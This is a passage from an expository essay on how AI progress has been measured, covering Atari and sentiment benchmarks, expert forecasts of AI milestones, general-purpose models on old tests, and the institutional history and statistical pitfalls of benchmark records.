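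Brundage had asked Marc Bellemare, the ALE paper's lead author, to help judge the results. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X held the record but thought comparing it with earlier systems was partly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He thought all three forecasts about the median and mean would have been wrong if the systems had used equal computing power, although scores had risen significantly. The trend line was based on systems that had used much less computing power, so its forecast was right partly by luck.

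### The Brier score

Brundage graded himself with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 80% forecast for the median came true, so it adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. The 70% forecast for Montezuma's Revenge did not come true, so it adds (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

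Brundage reported a score of 0.22 and called it slightly better than chance. His calculation included a sub-forecast about which methods would help with transfer learning, which he had said he would leave out. Without it, the eleven forecasts in the table give 0.21. Brundage hadn't thought to include Bellemare's condition of equal computing power in his forecasts. If that condition is applied, the three forecasts about the median and mean count as failures and the score becomes 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time.

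He concluded that his extrapolations had done better than his forecasts based on the opinions of a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a research area was. Wherever he was wrong, he had overestimated progress. He gave this only limited weight, since several forecasts had no upper limit and so could not have underestimated it.

### The advances missing from the trend

Brundage set the threshold for Montezuma's Revenge at 120% of the professional tester's score. One run of the 2016 agent that used estimated visit counts had already passed it, but he did not count single runs because papers usually report averages. Random network distillation's average score passed the threshold in 2018, about a year later than he had forecast.

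Transfer learning means using what a system has learned on one task to do better on another. Brundage had forecast something "really impressive" in this area, such as a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, or a result that seven out of ten experts would call impressive. He asked Sebastian Ruder, a specialist in the subject, about it. Ruder saw significant progress in 2017 but doubted that experts would agree on any one achievement.

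Ruder co-authored ULMFiT, a successful case of transfer learning published in 2018. OpenAI's sentiment neuron had already appeared in 2017, but Brundage's review does not mention it. The transfer learning that soon changed the field came from text prediction, whereas Brundage had thought the advance might come from games or from Universe, OpenAI's collection of games and other computer tasks for training agents.

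The median Atari score can rise without any progress on these two problems. How badly an agent does in its worst games doesn't affect the median, so failing at Montezuma's Revenge doesn't lower it. Each game has its own network, so the median would be the same whether or not anything learned in one game helped in another. A good forecast of next year's median therefore gave no information about when progress on either problem would come.

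In March 2016, before he made the forecasts, Brundage described the field's recent successes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* as "general approaches for building narrow systems" and warned that they did not imply much progress toward general systems. General systems would require transfer learning, which had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to DQN or AlphaGo. Two failed forecasts are too few to show that such breakthroughs are unpredictable. Brundage had no trend to extrapolate for transfer learning, and for Montezuma's Revenge he relied mainly on optimistic experts.

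### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016 of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. The survey included 32 milestones, and each respondent saw four, chosen at random.

The Atari milestone required an AI to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". A note added that this included games like Frostbite, which require planning and had been difficult for DQN. Respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

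Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Only 19 and 20 people answered the two versions of the Atari question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the medians:

| Version | Median answers for Atari |
|---|---|
| Years until a given chance | 10% by 2021, 50% by 2026, 90% by 2031 |
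| Chance within a given time | 50% by 2026, 60% by 2036, 92.5% by 2066 |

The two groups agreed on 2026 but disagreed widely about what would happen if AI missed that date. The first group thought success by 2031 was very likely, while the second saw a 40% chance that AI would still not have succeeded by 2036.

### Whether Agent57 met the milestone

When DeepMind announced Agent57's result in 2020, Grace checked it against the survey question in four steps. She first asked whether the human scores came from professional testers. They did for at least 49 of the games, and she assumed a similar standard for the rest. She then asked whether the agent used game-specific knowledge, and thought it did not under any likely meaning of the phrase.

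The third step was harder, because the question said "all Atari games" and there are hundreds. Grace thought that respondents had probably meant the standard benchmark. Even if they meant every game, an agent that could play the benchmark games could probably play the others, because researchers had drawn 50 of the benchmark games at random from a longer list. Eight years of research might have favoured methods that suit the benchmark, but she doubted that a lab would need more than a year to overcome this. In the last step, she looked for other problems with the result and knew of none. She suggested waiting a few weeks, and concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible.

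If Grace is right, the milestone was reached less than four years after the survey, before the date by which the median respondent gave it a 10% chance. This isn't strong evidence against the respondents' forecasts, because well-calibrated forecasters should expect about three of 32 milestones to arrive before their 10% dates, and the 10% date for this milestone came from only 19 people.

Later scorers disagreed with her. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, listed the Atari milestone as unmet, but he had reworded it as beating "the best human Atari players", a much higher standard than beating professional testers. In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities also marked it as unmet. It gave the whole survey a Brier score of 0.21 and found that the score would have been worse if respondents had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner (0.29)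 or later (0.26). The calculation used a 10% chance for the Atari milestone, so counting it as met would change its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81 and raise the overall score to between 0.23 and 0.24.

The survey had a second Atari question, about beating human novices in half of the games after only 20 minutes of play. Respondents expected this sooner, with a median date of 2021 for a 50% chance, but both Alexander and Rethink Priorities counted it as unmet in 2023. The first question set no limit on experience, so Agent57 could meet it with 41 years of play per game, which the second question's 20-minute limit ruled out.

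### The language milestones

The same survey covered writing, translation and answering questions. The dates in the second column are medians from the version in which respondents gave years.

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | Year met, according to Alexander | Met by February 2023, according to Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | Yes |
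| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | Yes |
| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | 2026 | 2022 | Yes |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2021 | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 2023 | No |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Not by 2023 | No |

Rethink Priorities concluded that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the respondents expected, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly. The conclusion about games is less certain because it depends partly on counting the Atari milestone as unmet.

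The essay forecast looks very accurate in only one version of the question. Among respondents asked for years, the median date for a 50% chance was 2023. Those asked for probabilities put the chance at 25% by 2026 and 50% by 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got 9.6 years, or early 2026, slightly later than their combined figure of 8.8 years for Atari.

Many of the medians are suspiciously round. The answers for Atari, 5, 10 and 15 years, are identical to those for six other milestones, including assembling any Lego set and reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor. Alexander suspects that people who haven't worked out a view choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty. If so, the answers are weak evidence about Atari in particular.

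Repeat surveys give mixed support to this idea. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016. In the 2022 survey, however, the forecast dates were a median of three years later. Respondents gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being met by 2027, seven years after the result that Grace thought had probably met it. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

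### Charts of the whole field

ChatGPT met those five milestones as a single system, which a list of separate milestones doesn't record. *AI Progress Measurement* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a project of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), did have an entry for this kind of success. It collected published results from across AI and sorted them into problems, such as understanding images, and metrics, such as the score on a particular dataset. One metric was "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system", but the project had no result for it.

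At its last count, the project had 1,745 measurements on 135 metrics. It counted each Atari game as a separate metric, so Atari games made up 57 of the 135 metrics and 46 of the 66 marked as solved. Someone who used the share of solved metrics to gauge AI progress would mostly have been measuring progress on Atari. Of the project's 58 problems, 34 had no metric. One of these was transfer between arcade games, for which the code contained only a few suggestions, such as playing one shooting game well after training on another.

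The tables also combined results from different tests. They listed scores of 3,069, 1,620 and 634 for DQN in the game Alien, depending on the paper and on how each game started. A chart of such numbers can show a rise or fall when only the test has changed.

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, also began in 2017. Brundage hoped that people would use both collections to study how predictable AI progress is. He had already proposed keeping several records for each task, such as one for systems with little computing power and another for systems with a lot. A single series of records can't show whether results improved because of better methods or bigger computers, which was Bellemare's objection to Ape-X.

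Our World in Data's *Performance of artificial intelligence systems on Atari games* plots the average human-normalised score over 57 games for systems published between October 2017 and March 2022. The labelled record-holders are Rainbow, R2D2, MuZero and GDI-H3. Agent57 is not among them because its average was lower than MuZero's. The line of records therefore does not rise in spring 2020, when Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human tester in every game.

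## General-purpose models on the old tests

To classify a film review with a general-purpose model, a user writes a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and pastes in the review. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no solved examples and few-shot prompting if it contains some. Neither method changes the model's weights. Researchers usually compare the general-purpose model with a much smaller specialized model, related to BERT and fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task.

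In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) tried several prompts on SST-2 with two inexpensive models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini scored between 91% and 93%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash between 85% and 95%. With the better prompts and no fine-tuning on the benchmark, the models roughly matched the records of 2017 and 2018, though not T5's 97.5% from 2019. Changing only the prompt moved Gemini's score by about ten points, as much as the record rose between 2013 and BERT. Both models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared, so current models can probably do better.

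Results in other languages are mixed. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most prompted models at classifying texts by genre and topic. The paper's explanation is that a model can work out what "positive" means from ordinary usage, whereas genre and topic labels follow dataset-specific guidelines. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models beat prompted ones at sorting Turkish texts into three classes.

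### Whether the models had seen the test

SST-2 has been public since 2013, so its sentences and labels may well be in the web text that language models train on. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated this risk by questioning models about the benchmark's subject, general properties, sentences and labels, then using a formula to combine the answers into a risk between 0% and 100%. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 94.6% on SST-2 and had an estimated risk of 67.6%.

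The risk figure is not the share of the test that a model has memorised. Xu and colleagues multiply accuracy by one minus the risk to get an adjusted score, which for a smaller Qwen model is

92.86% × (1 − 0.50) = 46.43%

This is worse than guessing, so it can't be the model's true ability, and they don't present it as such.

They also tested how exposure to the benchmark affects scores. A model with 1.3 billion weights and no sign of contamination scored 29.2% on SST-2. After further training on the benchmark's sentences, it scored 94.6% without labels and 94.9% with them. A contaminated model can thus reach a score that looks like a record. But guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so the 29.2% suggests that the original model often failed to give a usable answer, and part of the gain may come from learning the format. Memorised answers can't explain most of the gain, since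 adding the labels made almost no difference.

### A sentiment test with new labels

A test with newly written labels avoids much of this problem. For *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) collected sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists, and two people labelled them independently. The models may have trained on some of the tweets, but not on these labels. The specialists trained on 2,235 sentences, while the prompted models received only the annotators' instructions. All were tested on the same 479 sentences.

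The main measure, macro-F1, is highest when a system finds every sentence in each class and assigns no others to it. It gives all classes equal weight, including rare ones. In the five-class task, which separates strong from mild sentiment, either annotator's label counts as correct.

| System | Three classes, macro-F1 | Five classes, macro-F1 | Five classes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 0.896 | 0.838 | 86.2% |
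| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 0.891 | 0.786 | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.882 | 0.705 | 77.0% |
| NepBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.877 | 0.721 | 86.3% |
| IndicBERTv2, fine-tuned | 0.867 | 0.734 | 85.9% |
| Classifier on word and character counts | 0.766 | 0.633 | 72.9% |

With three sentiment classes, Claude's lead over NepBERTa is small enough that it could be due to chance. With five, the two have almost the same accuracy, but Claude's macro-F1 is statistically significantly higher because it did better on the rare extreme classes. The training set had only 14 sentences that both annotators labeled strongly negative, too few for a specialist model to learn the class well, whereas Claude could already recognize strongly negative sentences to some extent.

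The result also depended on a setting in NepBERTa's software. By default, the software deletes many of the vowel signs in Nepali text, which lowers NepBERTa's three-class score from 0.877 to 0.793. With the default setting, Claude would have led by ten points, mostly because of the deleted vowel signs.

Baral and colleagues left out 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed about whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

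### Aspects, irony and emotions

Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies opinions about specific things in a text, such as praise for the soup and a complaint about the waiter in the same restaurant review. In the hardest version, a system must list every opinion in a sentence with four parts: the thing discussed, its category, the words that express the opinion, and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. An answer counts only if all four parts match the official ones exactly.

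Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Is All You Need*, tested Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion weights. On one set of restaurant reviews, a plain zero-shot prompt gave an F1 score of 30.1 out of 100. They then asked for the four parts in all 24 possible orders and took a vote among the answers in which the model was most confident, which raised the score to 41.2. With 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, this method averaged about 58.7. A fine-tuned version of T5 with 220 million weights scored 60.4.

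Examples probably help so much because exact matching rewards knowing the dataset's conventions, such as whether to mark "soup" or "the soup". The best score, 66.5, came from Gemma itself, a general-purpose model, after fine-tuning for this task.

Irony is hard to classify because the literal words suggest the wrong sentiment. Schmitt and colleagues found that asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%, while GPT-4o-mini did best when given solved examples. They also cite a 2024 benchmark of sarcasm detection in which eleven large language models did worse than fine-tuned models.

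Older comparisons support the same conclusion. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) summarises one that covered 26 datasets. Prompted models did satisfactorily on simple sentiment, fell behind on more complex tasks, and led when labelled examples were scarce. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) cites another in which small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude on every task, including emotions. The Nepali results suggest that newer models have closed at least part of this gap.

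### Atari without game training

Before general-purpose models could play Atari games, researchers had tried to build one network that could play many of them. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that performed 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Google's multi-game decision transformer, from the same year, learned 41 Atari games. Both learned largely from recordings of specialist agents, which had to master the games first.

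Vision-language models, language models that also accept images, can attempt a game from written instructions. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine of them on 20 Atari games. It used fast games that a person can understand from a 30-second clip, which excludes games like Montezuma's Revenge.

At each turn, the model receives the rules, the current screen, and short clips of its last three turns and of the last three turns in which it earned points or lost a life. It replies with brief reasoning and one to ten joystick actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model generates its reply. Each run covers 30 seconds of play, and the game restarts if it ends early. Each model had ten runs per game, with sticky actions off.

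The nine models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini; Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; DeepSeek V3.1; and GLM 5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play was consistently near the bottom. Some scores were still very low, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 4.5 points per run in Breakout.

For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could download agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, one for each game. These specialized agents ranked first on 14 of the 16. They had been trained on the games they were tested on, while the general models had only instructions and a few clips. But the pause helped the general models, which would have played very poorly in real time.

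### Which way the ball is moving

To find out why the models played badly, Fu and colleagues wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about short sequences of game images and asked each question five times. Perception questions are about what is on the screen, motion questions are about which way something is moving, and decision questions are about which move to make next. The table shows some of the results, with each model's reasoning effort in brackets.

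| Model | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (off) | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |

Across all the settings tested, accuracy on motion ranged from 47% to 74%, although many of the questions offered only two answers, such as left or right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every perception question right but misjudged motion in about a third of cases. In one Breakout run, it described a ball moving down and to the left as moving down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times. More reasoning didn't reliably help, perhaps because a model that has misjudged the direction of motion bases its plan on that mistake.

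Models also mistook earlier positions for current ones. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as being to the chicken's right after the car had already crossed to the left. Fu and colleagues took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged positions and prompted it again. The model made a spatial error in 11 cases when the prompt included the full history and in 3 when it included only the current screen.

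Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked a larger sample of 300 turns and found 106 mistakes. The largest group, with 41, was errors about motion or where something was heading. These counts are less certain than the quiz results because GPT-5.6-Sol can misread the screen too.

The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, was newer than any of the players and answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, so the weakness that AtariBench identified may be shrinking quickly. That score doesn't show how well the model would play, since a player has to get many such judgements right in a row and act on them.

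### Text versions and speed records

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested models without images. In *TextAtari*, they converted the console's memory into sentences that give the positions of objects such as Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts. They ran three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 23 games, stopping each run at 1,000 steps to save money. The models fell well short of human players, so poor vision was not their only problem. However, models of that size are weak by current standards.

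Newer models can get through longer games, but slowly. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast models complete parts of nine video games, none of them Atari games. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. Opus 5 was fastest, taking 160,021 frames, about four times the human record of roughly 40,435. Grok 4.6 took almost twelve times the record.

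In a second version of the test, a model edits a complete list of moves, replays it from the start and sees the result, up to 200 times. Like the Brute, this method works only because the games are deterministic. The best runs on the first level of SuperTux, a free platform game, took 18% longer than the human record. Fujinuma and colleagues included SuperTux because far less has been written about it than about Super Mario Bros., so a model is less likely to have learned a good route from its training text.

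### Models that write the player

A model that chooses moves slowly and unreliably may still be able to write a program that chooses them. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly revise Python programs for three Atari games. The programs scored 21 in Pong (DQN scored 20), 353 in Breakout (DQN 302) and 1,200 in Space Invaders (DQN 1,383). The work relied on considerable help from other software, which supplied the position and speed of every object, and from the researchers, who wrote starter code and hints about strategy.

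Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave less guidance and compared the two ways of using a model directly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored −17 in Pong when it chose each move itself and +18 when it wrote a program. An early version of the program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After seeing a record of the game, the model changed the target to

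target height = ball height + 5 × ball speed

where the speed is the vertical distance the ball moves per step. It also made the paddle stop closer to its target, and the score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. Anyone can read in the code that this player follows the ball, whereas it took researchers years to find out that trained networks were watching the opponent's paddle.

The programs beat the same model in all six Atari games when it chose the moves itself. They also beat PPO agents trained for 20 million steps in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost to them in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Ahmed and colleagues report the best game from each run, which overstates the method's typical performance because its revisions often made the play worse. Their programs also received object positions instead of images.

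In part of a much larger experiment, Weng (2026, *Learning Beyond Gradients*) removed that help. He used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, one of the models that had mostly lost to specialists in AtariBench. In Breakout, an early program returned the ball reliably but got stuck at 387 points because the ball kept repeating a path that hit no bricks. Codex added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly after a long time without points. After further changes, the program reached the maximum score of 864. This version read the console's memory, but Codex later adapted it to work from images alone, and it reached the same score.

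Weng then ran Codex on all 57 standard games without human help, and barred it from training a neural network or reading the games' code. After almost ten million steps per game, the programs that worked from images had a median human-normalised score of 81%, close to the 88% and 92% of two versions of PPO. These figures do not include the cost of running Codex. Sticky actions were off, and at least one program depended on that, because its 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge came from a fixed sequence of 86 manoeuvres.

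Programs have done well outside Atari too. *AutoHarness* (2026) compared programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.2, a stronger model choosing its own moves, on 16 text games. The programs did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight, at almost no cost per game. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues let Codex with GPT-6 Astra read the source code of simulated environments, including StarCraft battles and grid worlds. The programs it wrote matched or beat trained agents with far less practice.

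### Breadth and the best score

The specialists' 14 wins in AtariBench and Claude's tie with NepBERTa are single-task results, so they don't measure breadth. Each specialist does only its own task, while GPT-5.4 played all 20 games with one set of weights and can also write software. Ranking these systems by their scores on a single game would usually put the specialist first and would not show this difference.

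Specialist models are still useful, even though general models are broader. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 200 runs in AtariBench cost about $522 for 100 minutes of play. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a trained PPO network chose a move in 77 millionths of a second, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.29 seconds, which is far too slow for Pong unless the game pauses for each move. Specialists can also need few labeled examples. With only 224 training sentences, NepBERTa scored 0.833 on the three-class Nepali task, about six points below Claude.

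General models were probably trained on thousands of film reviews and many descriptions of Atari games, so "zero-shot" means only that nobody trained them for the test on the task's labelled examples or rewards. That background helps make them useful, but it means that a tie with a specialist doesn't show equal skill at learning. NepBERTa learned the task from about two thousand labelled sentences, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much relevant text Claude had learned from.

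## Why records on one task were so common

The simplest explanation for single-task records is that before 2018 researchers had few systems that could handle many tasks with a single set of weights. Little of what a sentiment classifier or a DQN agent learned carried over to other tasks, so building a separate system for each task was usually the quickest way to a high score. By contrast, GPT-5.4 played all 20 games in AtariBench with a single set of weights.

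This explains why systems were narrow, but narrow systems don't have to lead to records. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews, archives and publication data to trace how AI researchers judged their work from the 1950s to 2021. The early programs they describe were at least as narrow as DQN. Some solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or moved simulated blocks, and later "expert systems" answered questions in one specialty using rules entered by hand. Researchers defended these programs with theories of intelligence and impressive demonstrations, but had no agreed way to compare them.

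The technical explanation also fails for the years after 2018. By then, one pretrained model could serve as the starting point for many tasks, but researchers kept publishing records, now often on collections of tasks such as GLUE. The narrowness of the systems explains why each record covered one task, but not why researchers measured progress in records at all.

### DARPA's contests

For decades DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was the main funder of American AI research. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programs, believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million. Program managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work they funded. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers gauged progress at meetings partly from the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".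 In the late 1980s, after expert systems disappointed their buyers, the field lost much of its funding.

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. DARPA became interested again in the mid-1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with only a small budget, proposed a contest that would show the agency what it was getting for its money. DARPA would choose the task and the measure, such as the share of words transcribed correctly. Teams would build their programs on shared data, and the agency would score them on recordings that no team had seen. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became known as the common task method, or Common Task Framework.

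Charles Wayne, another program manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two programs. Carnegie Mellon University's program relied on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and what signal it tends to produce. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's program won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams taking part, it beat the rule-based program decisively, which settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

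The contests also changed researchers' everyday work. With a well-defined, efficient test, they no longer had to wait for infrequent evaluations and could measure each change to a program, keeping the ones that helped. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites the language researcher Kenneth Church on this point.

The idea predates DARPA's involvement. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of its principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and note that he mailed the dataset to other researchers. Moritz Hardt, in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that benchmarks had some life in the 1960s, went dormant in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. The idea was therefore available for almost thirty years before it became popular, which happened when the field's main funder insisted on it.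 This is fairly good evidence for the institutional explanation, although faster computers and more digital data came at about the same time and also favoured programs that learn from examples.

The practice soon spread to other areas, such as image recognition, and no longer needed DARPA. Netflix, Yelp and other companies sponsored their own contests. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to be accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences, though it was not always enough.

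### What the scores displaced

In most sciences a result gains acceptance slowly. Other researchers weigh its accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory value, and then build on it or ignore it. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking replaced much of this process with a single criterion, predictive accuracy, which let researchers judge a result at once.

As a result, tables that list only final accuracy largely replaced the learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Learning curves were popular in the early years of machine learning and gave researchers a reason to design methods that learn from little data. The sentiment neuron paper still included one, which was better evidence of progress than its record on SST-2.

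Koch and Peterson also argue that benchmarking made researchers cautious. If a paper needs a record, the safest approach is to make a small change to the current record-holder. In their analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level.

It is hard to blame benchmarks alone for the dominance of neural networks. By 2013 the field had been running contests for 25 years, and Koch and Peterson themselves write that several families of methods flourished side by side for most of that time. Neural networks pulled ahead when graphics processors and large datasets became available, because they could use both better than rival methods could. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and describe benchmarks as creating the conditions in which one approach could crowd out the others.

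Researchers disagreed about whether the lack of theory mattered. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its users could not explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that preferring a worse method because one has a theory for it is like looking for lost keys under the street light.

### Easy to check and easy to publish

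A reviewer can judge a record in seconds by comparing two numbers in a table. The author can usually download the data for free and copy the competing scores from earlier papers. Using a single task also avoids arguments about how to combine scores, such as whether Agent57 or MuZero was better at Atari. A new kind of test has none of these advantages, and its author must first persuade readers that it measures something worthwhile.

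Correcting a record brings much less credit than setting one. The failed replication of the IMDb result for paragraph vectors appeared partly in a footnote to a paper about a different method. As late as 2025, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* was still arguing for giving such work its own track.

If familiar tests make papers easier to publish, research should crowd onto a few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, tested this with Papers With Code, a website that catalogues machine-learning papers and the data they use. For each of 133 tasks they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income:

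G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. Five datasets that share 100 uses in the proportions 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 would give that figure. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

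The sources of the data were concentrated too. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample. Papers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use, while the equivalent figure in language research was 27.4%. The trend toward concentration was also weaker in language research, and its direction depended on the statistical model, so the finding applies less clearly to sentiment classification than to images.

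Incentives could explain why researchers concentrated on a few datasets, but there was also a practical reason. Two systems are easiest to compare on the same data, and good data is expensive. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank alone needed about 645,000 ratings. A group that can't afford to label its own data can still compete if someone else has paid for the labels, which Koch and colleagues count as a benefit of shared benchmarks. Their figures start in 2015, long after the habit had formed, so they are better evidence of how it persisted than of how it began.

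### The best of twenty equal systems

When many groups compete on one test, the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 groups each build a sentiment classifier, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. On the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, each score has a standard error of about 0.70 points. If the systems make their errors independently, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

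90% + 1.87 × 0.70% ≈ 91.3%

The winning group appears to lead by 1.3 points, or about 24 sentences, although its system is no better than the others. A single system has about a 7% chance of scoring 91% or more. The chance that all 20 fall short is about 0.93²⁰, or 23%, so the chance that at least one reaches 91% is about 77%. The top score therefore tends to overstate how good the winning system is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The paper *Inference on Winners* describes the same bias when someone picks the policy that did best in a randomised trial or the investment strategy with the best past returns.

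In practice the effect is smaller, because different systems tend to fail on the same sentences. If the test happens to contain a lot of sarcasm, all 20 scores will fall together, and this shared bad luck doesn't help anyone win. Only the luck that differs between systems matters. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

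| Correlation of errors | When one system is wrong, chance that another is too | Expected best score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 90.9% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 90.7% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90.4% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the winner would gain about 0.9 points from luck, nearly the margin by which paragraph vectors took the record in 2014.

A tuning set protects against part of this problem. A group that builds 20 versions of its system should choose among them using SST-2's 872 tuning sentences and run only the chosen one on the test set. Luck in that choice then inflates the tuning score but not the test score. A tuning set doesn't prevent selection between groups, though. If 20 groups each test one system and only the best result is impressive enough to publish, readers will see only that result, with its score inflated by luck.

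The record also tends to rise as more systems are tested, even if the systems don't improve, because only the highest score counts. If every system had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the expected record would be 90.8% after five systems, 91.3% after 20 and 91.8% after 100. Luck on this scale could explain many of the individual steps in SST-2's history, but not the whole rise.

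### Tuning, weak baselines and random seeds

Groups also differ in how much work they put into tuning their systems. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, estimated the score a researcher should expect after trying a given number of settings. On the five-class version of the Stanford treebank, the team compared a convolutional network with logistic regression, a much simpler method based on word counts, training each with 50 random choices of settings. Logistic regression had the higher expected score on the tuning data with fewer than 10 tries, but the network overtook it with more. Two honest researchers who tried different numbers of settings could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which method is better.

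On SST-2, the best way to use the pretrained model ELMo also depended on computing time. With very little time, ordinary word vectors beat both frozen and fine-tuned ELMo. With between about six hours and a day, keeping ELMo frozen gave the best expected result, and with ten days, fine-tuning it was better than freezing it. Few papers reported enough for readers to account for this. In a random sample of 50 papers from a leading language conference in 2018, 74% reported at least some of the settings of their best models, but no more than 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried.

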